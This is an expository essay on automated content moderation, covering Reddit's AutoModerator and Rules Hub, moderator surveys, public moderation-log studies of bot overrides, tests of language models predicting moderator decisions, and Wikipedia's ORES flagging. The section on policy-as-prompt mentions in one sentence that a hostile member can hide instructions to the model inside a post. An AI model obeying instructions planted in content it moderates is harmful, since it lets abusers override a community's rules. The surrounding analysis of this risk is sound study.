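
Returning to an item after acting on it is also awkward. An item disappears from the queue after the first action, even when the moderator still intends to lock the thread or ban the author. One respondent sometimes had second thoughts and found it tricky to go back. Another complained that the log could contain up to three entries for the same piece of content, which made it hard to tell whether a user was a repeat offender. Multiple entries would also make it harder for a team to audit its own decisions.

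### The limits of self-reports

Moderators are the best source on their own reasons. A log could show that someone reviews the oldest posts first, but not that they do so out of fairness. Interviews can also reveal grievances that logs don't record and routines that designers did not expect, such as starting in the middle of the queue to avoid colleagues.

Moderators' accounts are a poor source on how accurate flaggers are. A person who follows a wrong flag without checking it doesn't know there is a mistake to report. The students in Skitka's study even underestimated their computer aid's accuracy while following its bad instructions. Suppose two moderators both say they trust AutoModerator with spam, but 95% of its spam removals are correct in one's subreddit and only 60% in the other's. Only the first moderator's trust is sensible, even though both said the same thing. To tell sensible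 trust from misplaced trust, a researcher needs to know how each moderator responds to flags and which of those flags were right.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan acknowledge that respondents may have given simplified accounts of their routines, or described good practice instead of what they do. They also did not ask moderators which habits they used in which communities. Their results therefore can't show whether moderators check less where the flagger is more precise, as the theory of compliance predicts.

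The moderators who responded were probably more engaged than most. The researchers looked for moderators who had posted in five forums about moderation, then wrote to the subreddits those people ran. They contacted 1,400 of 1,646 eligible English-speaking communities before stopping early, because an unrelated study done without a community's consent had made moderators distrust researchers. The 110 respondents came from 100 subreddits, about 7% of those contacted. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to Reddit as a whole, but the range of practices is still informative.

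### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit hopes to replace part of AutoModerator with Rules Hub. Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a community's rule, while AutoModerator looks for listed words. Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities by the August 2026 announcement.

Reddit, quoted in Social Media Today, says moderators choose which rules the software enforces and, much as with AutoModerator, whether it queues, filters or removes the posts it catches. They can preview a rule before turning it on and read logs of what it has done. According to the changelogs in Releasebot, the preview runs the rule on sample content, and moderators can use the audit log to see why a rule was triggered and adjust it. Horne describes the tool as optional.

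| | AutoModerator | Rules Hub |
|---|---|---|
| How moderators express a rule | As checks on words, accounts and other details | In plain language |
| What they can learn before switching it on | Little about its likely effect | How it treats sample content |
| What it can enforce | Whatever the checks can express | Rules that the model can support |
| What can change its behavior | An edit to the configuration | An edit to the rule, or an update to Reddit's model |

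The preview and the audit log address complaints that moderators made about AutoModerator, but they do not remove the underlying problem. A rule may handle every sample correctly and still raise hundreds of false alarms a month in a busy subreddit, because real posts are more varied than samples and most of them are harmless. A log of posts that triggered a rule also leaves out violations the rule missed.

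The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) stresses that Reddit intends to replace only AutoModerator's enforcement functions and keep the rest. Rules Hub would share enforcement with Post & Comment Guidance, which can prompt authors about a rule while they are still writing, and a set of Safety Filters for problems such as harassment. Reddit promised to leave existing enforcement alone until it had tested and proven the replacements together with moderators. Much depends on what counts as proof, since a replacement could remove as many posts as AutoModerator but not the same ones.

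Reddit has started Rules Hub with the communities that have the least existing configuration to replace. According to its changelogs, Reddit first extended the tool to subreddits created on or after July 5, 2026. From September 9 it added communities with no AutoModerator configuration and moderators who had signed up for early access. The October changelog mentions no further expansion. Good results in these new communities would be weak evidence of how Rules Hub would perform in an older subreddit with years of accumulated rules and exceptions.

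Reddit said the September update also let Rules Hub cover some rules it had not supported before, so some rules that had been off might come on. It said it would contact the affected communities first. An AutoModerator rule does the same thing until someone edits it, but moderators may have to relearn when to trust Rules Hub after an update, even if nobody in their subreddit has changed the rule.

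### Newcomers and the case for replacing AutoModerator

Reddit's main public argument for the change, in a statement quoted by Stuff (2026), is that new users run into invisible barriers such as minimum account ages and minimum karma, the points that members earn when others vote for their posts. Many subreddits use these barriers to keep out spam. If a model can judge a post by its content, moderators have less need for such crude cues about its author.

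The cues might not go away. In an earlier announcement of its Reputation Filter, one of the Safety Filters, Reddit said it uses signals such as karma and account verification to catch likely spammers. If a subreddit dropped its own karma rule and turned on this filter, a newcomer might face much the same barrier, set by Reddit's software instead of the moderators. The moderators would no longer have to write the rule, but they would also know less about what the threshold was.

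Scott observes in *Reddit mods* that the karma requirement that frustrates first-time posters also stops people who open new accounts to get around a ban. Removing it helps both groups unless the model can tell them apart by what they write. The model could plausibly do this for obvious spam, but it would be harder with a banned member whose first few posts are polite.

Scott's piece, a news brief, also relays moderators' responses from r/modnews, the forum where Reddit tells moderators about changes. One called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said that migration remained the goal.

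A few comments can't establish what most moderators think, and people with objections are more likely to comment. The count of two rules in eight comes from a single subreddit, and Reddit's September update may have raised it. The vice president's concession is stronger evidence, because the company had an incentive to present the tool favorably. The complaint is about coverage, not accuracy. Even if Rules Hub enforced those two rules better than AutoModerator did, the subreddit would still need something to enforce the other six.

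### Whether a written prompt is enough

Policy-as-prompt means writing a moderation policy in ordinary language and giving it to a language model as an instruction. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that the approach can't provide proper community governance by itself. They do not discuss Rules Hub, but it appears to work in much the same way.

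They recognize why people like the approach. A team can change its policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model, so it could respond quickly to a new kind of abuse. The model might also save moderators time and spare them distressing material. On Reddit, if only a few people in a team can write AutoModerator rules, plain language could also let the others take part, and more of them could notice when a rule doesn't match what the team meant.

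The first objection is that a model may not follow an instruction even if people can read it. Language models give the instructions of the company that built them priority over those of its customers and users. Neumann and colleagues point out that a moderation rule is only one instruction in this hierarchy. Suppose a support group for victims of harassment lets members quote the threats they have received. If the model has a higher-priority instruction to treat every threat as a violation, the group's exception may have no effect, and its moderators may not be able to see why. A hostile member can also hide instructions to the model inside a post.

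Neumann and colleagues therefore want teams to test prompts before relying on them, for instance through a sensitivity analysis. A team could write the same rule in several ways that its members consider equivalent, run each version on the same 200 posts, and count how many decisions change. If the model removes noticeably different posts under "no personal attacks" than under "do not attack other members", the wording is affecting decisions in a way nobody intended. Stable results would not prove the decisions right, since a model can make the same mistake under every wording. The tests also take time, which reduces the advantage of editing a policy in seconds.

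Their other objection would apply even to a model that followed instructions perfectly. Moderators who apply a rule themselves discuss odd cases, hear appeals and notice when the community's idea of acceptable behavior is changing. If a model applies the rule instead, they get less of this practice and may lose the knowledge they need to improve it. They might also start wording the community's rules however the model handles them best. Some might keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, so members would read one version of the rule while the model applied another.

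No experiment has tested this argument about likely effects, and some of it applies to AutoModerator too. For example, one community changed its rules to suit software by making image captions compulsory. Most members would also find a prompt easier to read than a configuration file. For many subreddits, the realistic alternative to a language model is a keyword list that removes posts without discussion, and a prompt might involve more of the community in rule-making than such a list does.

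The setting moderators choose also affects how much practice they lose. If Rules Hub sends posts to the queue, moderators still make each decision, although only on the posts it selects. If it removes posts outright, they may see only the removals someone complains about. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for its actions, and that people should be able to contest those actions. The queue setting comes close to meeting this standard if moderators do more than confirm the flags.

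Researchers could test some of these predictions by comparing a subreddit's rules before and after it adopts Rules Hub, to see whether the wording drifts toward what the model handles well. They could also have moderators judge the same posts independently at the start and again a year later. If practice matters as much as argued here, moderators should come to agree less about the rules they have automated than about those they still apply themselves.

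### Why moderators want control

Nayak and colleagues studied what 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India would delegate to an automated moderator before they had one. Each administrator first wrote rules for their group with the help of Meta's AI chatbot. They then looked at mock-ups of a bot that could scan messages, suggest rules and ask the administrator how to respond to a violation.

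Administrators' opinions depended largely on the kind of group they ran. Those who ran large, formal groups, such as university or neighborhood groups, liked having help with rules they had overlooked and thought the bot's summaries would strengthen their authority. Those who ran groups of friends or relatives often saw written rules as unnecessary or even harmful, because they kept order through personal relationships and hints. Both kinds of administrator wanted to choose which tasks to give the AI and to adjust the tone of what it wrote. Many also wanted members to have a say, and disliked the idea of a system that took instructions from the administrator alone.

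The bot in the mock-ups never ran in a real group, so the study shows what administrators wanted before using it. Administrators might delegate more after months of clearing a queue by hand, or less after having to apologize for a bot's mistakes. The participants were also young and had all attended college. Still, computer scientists and people with little experience of AI had similar attitudes, which suggests that the wish for control did not come simply from unfamiliarity with the technology.

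That wish comes partly from moderators having to answer for mistakes. When AutoModerator wrongly removes a post, members complain to the subreddit's moderators, who have to explain a decision that none of them made. This is easier if they can find the rule responsible and change it. A moderator might therefore reasonably prefer a crude rule they understand to a more accurate model whose decisions they can't explain, at least where members expect an explanation.

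Not every moderator wants to be so closely involved. Four respondents to Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey avoided the queue. One of them ran two subreddits with millions of members each and left most of the work to AutoModerator and custom AI systems. This moderator wanted to automate moderation away and spend the time building the community. However, they had chosen this approach themselves and had set up the tools.

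Reddit's moderators also have reason to worry that the company will take their tools away. In the survey, 28 respondents used browser extensions or other tools from outside Reddit, or wrote their own bots. One said that changes to the site had broken their extensions and made moderation more cumbersome than two years earlier. According to The Next Web, new prices for access to Reddit's data in 2023 forced popular outside apps to shut down and set off a protest across the site. Reddit is now closing all public access to that data. According to changelogs in Releasebot, the remaining access will end in March 2027, and bots must move to Reddit's own developer platform. The company presents the change as a defense against scraping and automated abuse.

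A moderator who opposes Rules Hub may therefore doubt the model's judgment, or may accept its judgment but doubt that Reddit will keep the tool working as the community needs. Better accuracy would address only the first doubt. Surveys of moderators' trust in Rules Hub would need to ask about the model and the company separately, since a moderator can distrust Reddit and still follow the model's flags without checking them.

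## What moderation logs show about overrides and misses

Reddit logs the actions of each subreddit's moderators, including AutoModerator and other bots. These logs show how often moderators corrected the software, while interviews can only provide moderators' own estimates. Most subreddits keep their logs private, but some publish them by adding an account called publicmodlogs to the moderation team. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of these public logs to study how often moderators reverse each other's decisions and those of their bots.

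The dataset contains about 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits. It ends on November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to avoid any effect of language models on moderation. Bots took 44% of the actions and people took the rest. Many of the subreddits were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, and all had volunteered to publish their logs, so the results may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

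### What counts as a disputed case

Alipour and colleagues treat a comment and all the decisions on it as one case. A case is disputed if at least two moderators acted on it and they did not all take the same action. In their example, AutoModerator removes a comment because it contains a listed word, a moderator approves it, and another moderator removes it again. They count the last action as correct because that decision stood.

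Under this definition, disputed cases can reveal a bot's wrongful removals but hardly ever its misses. Suppose AutoModerator ignores an abusive comment and a moderator removes it an hour later. The log contains only the moderator's action, so the case counts as undisputed even though AutoModerator missed a violation.

The undisputed cases that involve a bot also include both removals that a moderator checked and confirmed and removals that no one reviewed.

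### How often people reverse bots

The main results are percentages of different things:

| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 13.54% belong to disputed cases | All 4,272,178 approvals and removals |
| 46.14% belong to disputes that involve a bot | The 578,251 actions in disputed cases |
| 87.00% begin with a bot and end with a person | The disputed sequences that the researchers classified |
| 93.46% are a bot's removal followed directly by a person's approval | The sequences that begin with a bot and end with a person |

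The 13.54% is a share of actions, although the paper's abstract describes it as "one in seven moderation cases". A disputed case has at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions can come from no more than about 289,000 comments. Moderators therefore disputed at most 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or about one in 13.

The discussion section has a similar problem when it compares the 87%, which is a share of sequences, with the bots' 44% share of all actions. It concludes that bots cause a disproportionate amount of the disagreement, but the two percentages are hard to compare, and the 87% may not cover all the disputes. Cases with only human moderators account for 54% of disputed actions but at most 8% of the classified sequences. If both figures covered the same cases, a dispute among people would have to average more than 27 actions on a single comment, which seems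 very unlikely. It is safest to read the 87% as describing only the sequences that the researchers classified.

In those sequences, people mostly restored what bots had removed. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots, and it fits moderators' accounts of cleaning up after AutoModerator. But most of the sequences would be restorations even if bots missed far more comments than they wrongly removed, because a bot that leaves a comment alone creates no log entry for a person to reverse.

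Bots also rarely approve anything. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) analyzes logs gathered from 126 subreddits between June 2020 and January 2021. Two-thirds of the subreddits used publicmodlogs, and the others shared private logs after the researchers contacted 400 randomly chosen communities. On an average day, across all 126 subreddits, bots removed 7,222 posts and comments and approved 218, while human moderators removed 2,298 and approved 2,176. Bots made about 76% of the removals and 9% of the approvals.

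Some reversals are probably not corrections. Moderators sometimes remove every comment in a thread and restore them later, and Alipour and colleagues estimate that such bulk actions make up about 40% of the log. One bot in their data told members that it was filtering all comments by default, because the moderators feared intervention by Reddit's staff. If a moderator then released an ordinary comment from that filter, the case would count as a dispute, even though nobody had thought the comment broke a rule.

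### Which removals people dispute

Moderators and bots can attach a reason to an action. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, about one in six, had a reason that the researchers could interpret. They set aside reviews of whole threads and sorted the remaining reasons into categories.

Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which members of one subreddit disrupt another, also made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Whether a post breaks these rules often depends on what its author meant. Moderators seldom disagreed about formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, and they rarely reversed spam removals, even though bots catch much of the spam by matching keywords.

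Examples show how keyword rules go wrong. AutoModerator removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms, but the commenter was joking about being European. In another subreddit, a filter meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". Moderators reversed both kinds of removal. A person can see in a second or two that "entrenched" has nothing to do with the ban, so the high rate of reversals doesn't mean these cases were difficult.

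In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot" and "insane". One removed comment read, "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot". The commenter wasn't insulting anyone else, yet moderators rarely reversed such removals. They may have wanted a strict ban on the word, or they may not have checked the removals, and both would look the same in the log.

### Seniority

When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal tended to have served longer. Alipour and colleagues found 11,587 pairs of opposite actions by two people with known start dates. The person who made the reversal had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer (95% confidence interval: 37 to 65 days).

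They take this as evidence that experts correct less experienced colleagues. It could equally reflect authority, since a new moderator might hesitate to overturn a senior colleague who is wrong, while the senior one has no such worry. The study can't separate the two explanations because it treats the last action as correct, whoever took it. The gap is also small for a group in which some people had moderated for years, so less experienced moderators must often have reversed more experienced ones.

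In AI oversight, a company that retrains a flagger on reviewers' decisions should give senior reviewers' decisions more weight only if those reviewers are more accurate. Extra weight based on authority alone would teach the flagger the senior reviewers' habits.

### Whether language models can predict the outcome

Alipour and colleagues also tested six language models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half the cases were disputed, and each half contained equal numbers of final approvals and removals. Each model received the comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment.

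The test used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two outcomes were equally common.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
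| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

All six models did worse on disputes among people than on undisputed human decisions. Even on the undisputed ones, a score of about 0.6 is poor. The newest model, GPT-5 Mini, dates from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

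The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The researchers tried 11 prompts on the four open models, and scores varied across prompts more than twice as much for the small Qwen model as for the larger one. This supports the advice to test several wordings of a rule before relying on one.

A separate measurement helps to explain the pattern in the table. The researchers trained a smaller classifier on the same cases and calculated how much the text of each comment helped it to predict the outcome:

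```
PVI = log2 p(outcome | comment) − log2 p(outcome)
```

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. The first term uses the probability that the classifier gives to the actual outcome after reading the comment, and the second uses the probability it gives without reading the comment. The second probability is 50% because approvals and removals were equally common. If the classifier gives the actual outcome a 90% probability after reading a comment, the PVI is about 0.85. Moderators argued over one comment that calls something "a good experiment" before finally removing it. Its PVI was −2.9, which means the classifier gave removal only about a 7% chance.

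Disputes among people had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions, but disputes that involved a bot had higher PVI, so their outcomes were easier to predict from the text. In many of these cases, a keyword filter had caught a plainly harmless comment. The paper's conclusion that disputed cases are inherently harder therefore holds for disputes among people, but not for those a bot started.

The undisputed cases involving a bot were about as hard to predict as the disputes among people. This would be surprising if a bot's removal was correct whenever nobody reversed it. One explanation is that bots often act on something outside the text, such as the age of the account. Another is that many of these removals were mistakes that no person reviewed. Both are probably true to some extent, but the log doesn't show how much each contributes.

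In the abstract of the published version, Alipour and colleagues say that focusing on improving the models is unpromising. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this evidence. PVI measures how hard a case is only for one particular type of model. The models also saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which moderators often leave the queue to read. A stronger model with access to the whole thread might do much better.

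A better reason to expect a limit is that if two moderators disagree about a comment and the last one to act decides, the outcome depends partly on who happened to be online. No model can infer who was online from the comment. Local custom also matters. In a further analysis of the disputed cases, Llama 70B had about a 46% chance of matching a moderator's decision in subreddits at the lower end of the typical range and about a 60% chance in those at the upper end.

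### Why an override rate is not an error rate

A flagger's override rate, the share of its removals that moderators reverse, depends on how many removals people review and how well they review them, as well as on how many were wrong. A 5% override rate therefore doesn't show that the flagger was right 95% of the time.

Suppose four subreddits each have a bot that removes 1,000 posts a month. In all four, moderators mistakenly reverse 1% of the correct removals they review.

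| Subreddit | Removals that are wrong | What people review | Wrong removals they reverse, of those reviewed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Everything | 90% | 19% |
| B | 20% | The 10% that draw complaints, half of them wrong | 90% | 5% |
| C | 20% | Everything, in a hurry | 20% | 5% |
| D | 4% | Everything | 90% | 5% |

Subreddit D has an accurate bot. B and C have the same bad bot as A, but B's moderators see few of its removals and C's moderators mostly approve whatever it does. The logs of B, C and D would all show an override rate of about 5%. A manager who compared A with C would conclude that A had the worse bot, although they have the same bot and A has better reviewers.

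Automation bias makes this worse, because reviewers who defer to a flagger lower its override rate and make it look more trustworthy. If the override rate falls after a company installs a new flagger, the new flagger may be more accurate, or reviewers may be deferring to it more.

The real logs have this ambiguity. In the 24 subreddits that Alipour and colleagues studied, bots took about 1.9 million actions, and disputes involving a bot included at most about 133,000 reversals by people, or seven for every 100 bot actions. In Li and colleagues' data, people approved 2,176 items a day while bots removed 7,222, so even if every approval had reversed a bot, about 70% of the bots' removals would have stood. Neither study's data show how many of the removed items a person had read.

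Meta publishes a figure closer to an error rate, which it calls enforcement precision. This is the percentage of its removals that were correct, and it counts mistaken removals even if nobody reversed them. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in the third quarter of 2025. It removed less than 1% of content in total, so if the true figures were close to those two limits, about one removal in ten would have been wrong.

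### How often moderators disagree when they judge the same post

An override counts as a correction only if the person making it was right. Researchers have tested how consistent moderators are by having several of them judge the same comments independently.

In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), four of the subreddit's 19 moderators labeled 134 past comments, with two moderators labeling each comment. People on r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (Lucas, Alm and Bailey, 2019) describes a similar labeling exercise with comments from science discussions. The disagreement rates for the 2019 study come from *Venire*, a later paper about a tool that sends contentious posts to several moderators.

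| | r/ChangeMyView | Science discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Two moderators in the study disagreed with each other | 14% | 23% |
| Moderators in the study disagreed with the original decision | 26% | 28% |

*Venire* gives the rate for r/ChangeMyView as 16% in one place and 13% in another, but the original paper puts it at 14%.

Two people who both approve most comments can agree often by chance, so a disagreement rate of 23% is higher than it may sound. Lucas and colleagues' moderators had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of comments. The moderators agreed on 77%, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

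These rates limit what anyone can learn from a single human decision. Suppose each comment has a right answer, and two equally accurate moderators make their mistakes independently. If they disagree on 14% of comments, each is wrong about 8% of the time; if they disagree on 23%, each is wrong about 13% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are wrong more often than this, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement. When two such moderators disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so treating the last action as correct would be no better than choosing between them at random.

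The assumption is more reasonable when a person reverses a keyword filter, since the person can read the whole sentence while the filter only matches words. The 93% of bot-to-human sequences in which a person restored a comment are therefore better evidence of error than the disputes among people. They are not proof, because a tired moderator can restore a comment that should have stayed hidden.

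In both studies, moderators disagreed with the original decisions more often than with each other, although Koshy and colleagues warn against reading much into so small a pilot. Moderators may judge more carefully in a study than when they are busy moderating, or the original moderators may have known something about the conversation that the study left out. The disagreement may also reflect an unusual number of close calls in the r/ChangeMyView set, which was not a random sample. It deliberately included comments that members had reported but moderators had left up, and comments that moderators had removed without a report.

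When ordinary members of r/ChangeMyView judged the same comments, they disagreed with each other on 28% of them, twice the rate for moderators. Shared experience probably makes moderators more consistent. But members disagreed with the original decisions only slightly more often than the moderators did (30% compared with 26%).

People seem to object less to a moderation decision when they see it before judging the content themselves. Koshy and colleagues describe earlier research on Slashdot, a technology news site that asked moderators to review each other's decisions. The reviewers called 92% of the decisions fair. The comparison is rough because Slashdot's rules were different and a reviewer can find a decision fair without being sure they would have made it. But the same thing could happen in a moderation queue, where a moderator who asks whether a removal is reasonable will probably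 reverse fewer removals than one who reads the comment fresh and asks whether it breaks a rule.

### What nobody removed

Logs contain almost nothing about violations that both the bots and the moderators missed. To count those, someone has to search the comments that are still up.

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, did this for 97 of Reddit's most popular subreddits. They looked for violations of eight norms that most large subreddits share, including those against personal attacks, bigotry and links to pornography. Reading a random sample would have been slow because most comments break no rule. Instead, they trained one classifier on each subreddit's past removals and marked a comment for human review if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it.

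Three paid annotators then judged each comment in a sample of flagged comments, and the majority decided. To avoid biasing the annotators, the researchers did not tell them that a program had flagged the comments. Reddit's own queue doesn't take this precaution. The lead author also read some comments that the classifiers had not flagged and found that about 1% of them were violations.

Their calculation for one subreddit, r/videos, shows how the pieces fit together. In one run, the classifiers flagged about 25% of the comments that were still up. Roughly 20% of the flagged comments were violations, and so were 1% of the rest:

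```
0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575
```

About 5.75% of the comments on r/videos were therefore violations that nobody had removed. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times for all the subreddits, drawing new random samples from the data each time, to see how much the estimate could vary.

Only 1% of unflagged comments on r/videos were violations, but these violations made up 0.75 of the 5.75 percentage points, so the classifiers caught about 87% of the remaining violations. Park and colleagues put the classifiers' recall at 99%, apparently because 99% of unflagged comments were harmless. That is a different quantity from recall, and it will be high for almost any flagger when violations are rare.

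| | May 2016 to March 2017 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments still up that were violations | 6.25% (5.36% to 7.13%) | 4.28% (2.50% to 6.26%) |
| Violations that moderators or their bots had removed | 4.86% | 10.54% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. By this estimate, moderators and bots together left up about 95% of violations in the earlier period and 89% in the later one. The later figures are less certain because they cover only three weeks and use fewer annotations.

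Moderation caught some kinds of violation far more often than others. In the earlier period, moderators or bots removed about 35% of comments with links to pornography and 26% of those that abused moderators, but only about 4% of inflammatory political comments and misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A filter can recognize a web address, and moderators can easily notice abuse aimed at them without a flag. The low removal rate for slurs is harder to explain, since a keyword list should catch them, but perhaps many communities tolerate them.

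This possibility affects the whole estimate. The eight norms are common on Reddit, but a particular subreddit may not enforce all of them. One forbids telling another person that they are too sensitive, which many moderators would probably allow. In r/EnoughTrumpSpam, an anti-Trump subreddit, 14% of the comments still up were violations, but its moderators may have had no objection to inflammatory comments about Trump. Some of the comments that Park and colleagues count as missed violations are ones that a moderator saw and chose to leave. But the estimate also omits some real misses, because they did not count comments that broke only a subreddit's local rules.

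Even if half of the unremoved comments were acceptable to their communities, moderation in the later period would still have caught only about one violation in five. This is consistent with the finding that bots remove too much, because a keyword list can wrongly remove a comment for the word "entrenched" and still miss a cruel remark that uses no listed word. But moderators see wrongful removals much more easily than misses. If a team loosened its filters because it kept having to reverse them, its log would show fewer overrides the next month but no sign of any abuse that the stricter filters would have caught.

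## Natural experiments on Wikipedia and Reddit

Moderation logs record what moderators did with a flagged post, but not what they would have done without the flag. Natural experiments help estimate this by using situations in which something unrelated to a post's quality, such as an arbitrary cutoff or a breakdown, determines whether software flags it or acts on it. Researchers can then compare similar posts with and without automated moderation while the community operates as usual.

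### How Wikipedia scores and flags edits

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and anyone can *revert* (undo) an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Ordinary editors do most of the moderation on Wikipedia by checking and reverting each other's work. Many look for bad edits on the Recent Changes page, which lists the latest edits to the whole site, or on a watchlist of pages they follow.

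*ORES* (Halfaker, 2019) describes the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which scores Wikipedia edits in real time with several independent classifiers. Its damage model, a large set of small decision trees, gives each edit a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. The model learned partly from edits that volunteers had labeled and partly from established editors' edits, which its developers assumed were harmless. The designers of ORES also hoped to bring more people into Wikipedia's discussions about algorithms.

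The volunteers labeled edits without seeing the usual signs of who had made them, such as whether the editor had an account, so they had to judge each edit by what it changed. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared the model's scores with the human labels and found that the model still overestimated the risk from unregistered editors. It was also biased, though less so, against registered editors without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. The assumption that established editors' work was harmless may have contributed to the bias.

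RCFilters (Recent Changes filters) turns the scores into colored flags. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The yellow flag has the highest recall and the lowest precision, and the red flag the reverse. Moderators see only orange and red unless they change their settings. Next to the flag, the list shows whether the author has an account and a user page.

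### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied RCFilters on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would not isolate the effect of flagging, because flagged edits are worse on average and people would revert more of them anyway.

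Suppose the orange threshold is 0.60. An edit that scores 0.605 and one that scores 0.595 are almost equally likely to be damaging, but only the first gets an orange flag. If people revert far more edits at 0.605 than at 0.595, the flag is the likely reason.

The researchers kept edits whose scores lay within 0.03 of a threshold and fitted this equation separately for each color:

```
log[P / (1 − P)] = a + α1 × (s − c) + τ × F + α2 × (s − c) × F
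```

P is the probability that someone reverts the edit, s is the edit's score, and c is the threshold. F is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The term a accounts for each language edition's usual rate of reverts. α1 describes how reverts rise with the score below the threshold, and α2 allows for a different slope above it. τ is the jump at the threshold, which is the estimated effect of the flag.

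The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, so a flag multiplies the odds of a revert by e^τ. For the yellow flag, τ is 1.23, which gives a factor of about 3.4. If people revert 5.6% of edits just below the threshold, the odds are about 0.06. Multiplying by 3.4 gives odds of about 0.20, or a 17% chance of a revert.

A revert counted only if someone other than the edit's author made it within 48 hours. The researchers also used the score and threshold that applied at the time of each edit, because Wikipedia adjusted both over the years.

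The comparison is valid if editors can't control which side of the threshold their edits land on and if nothing else changes abruptly there. The first condition probably holds, since a vandal who tuned an edit to score 0.59 would gain little when other people and bots could still catch it. The second fails on some Wikipedia editions, where bots automatically revert edits that pass the red threshold, so part of the jump there may come from bots rather than people.

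### How the flags affected reverts

| Flag | Edits near the threshold | Reverted just below it | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 14.2 million | 5.6% | 17% |
| Orange | 2.3 million | 25% | 47% |
| Red | 0.4 million | 73% | 80% |

The counts cover all 23 editions, while the percentages are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia. By these estimates, a yellow flag tripled the chance of a revert and an orange flag nearly doubled it. The red flag added less because people already reverted most of the orange-flagged edits just below its threshold.

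Moderators see only a color and not the underlying score, so some deference to the flag is rational, as in the earlier example of 100,000 outputs. But the result is arbitrary for authors, because one of two nearly identical edits can be almost twice as likely to be undone.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore question whether moderation tools should use thresholds at all. They point to Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which lists edits in order of predicted risk so that moderators can start with the riskiest. A ranked list has no fixed cutoff, but edits below the point where moderators stop reading still go unchecked.

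The jump may also overstate what flags add to moderation as a whole. If moderators spend their time on flagged edits, they have less time for those just below the threshold, and may revert fewer of them than they would without RCFilters. Suppose that without flags, people would have reverted 35% of edits on both sides of the orange threshold. The flag would then have led to 12 more reverts per 100 edits above the threshold and 10 fewer below it, with little overall gain. The researchers tried to compare reverts before and after Wikipedia introduced ORES, but revert rates varied too much over time for them to measure the change.

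### A second study found much smaller effects

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same design to about four million edits made in 2019 and 2020 on 17 of the 23 editions. They also tested whether edits on either side of a threshold were alike, and found no jump in the length of the edit or the article, the number of external links, or the longest run of repeated characters. This supports the main assumption of both studies, but the two studies' estimates of the flags' effects differed widely.

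| Flag | TeBlunthuis and colleagues: odds of a revert multiplied by | Wang and Zhu: odds of a revert multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Orange | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| Red | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In a blog post about their study, TeBlunthuis and colleagues write that Wang and Zhu replicated much of their work. Wang and Zhu did replicate the direction of the effect, but not its size. Part of the difference could come from how the two teams handled changing thresholds. Wang and Zhu's formula has a single threshold for each flag on each Wikipedia edition. If Wikipedia moved a threshold during the period, they would have counted some unflagged edits as flagged and some flagged edits as unflagged, which would make the jump look smaller than it was.

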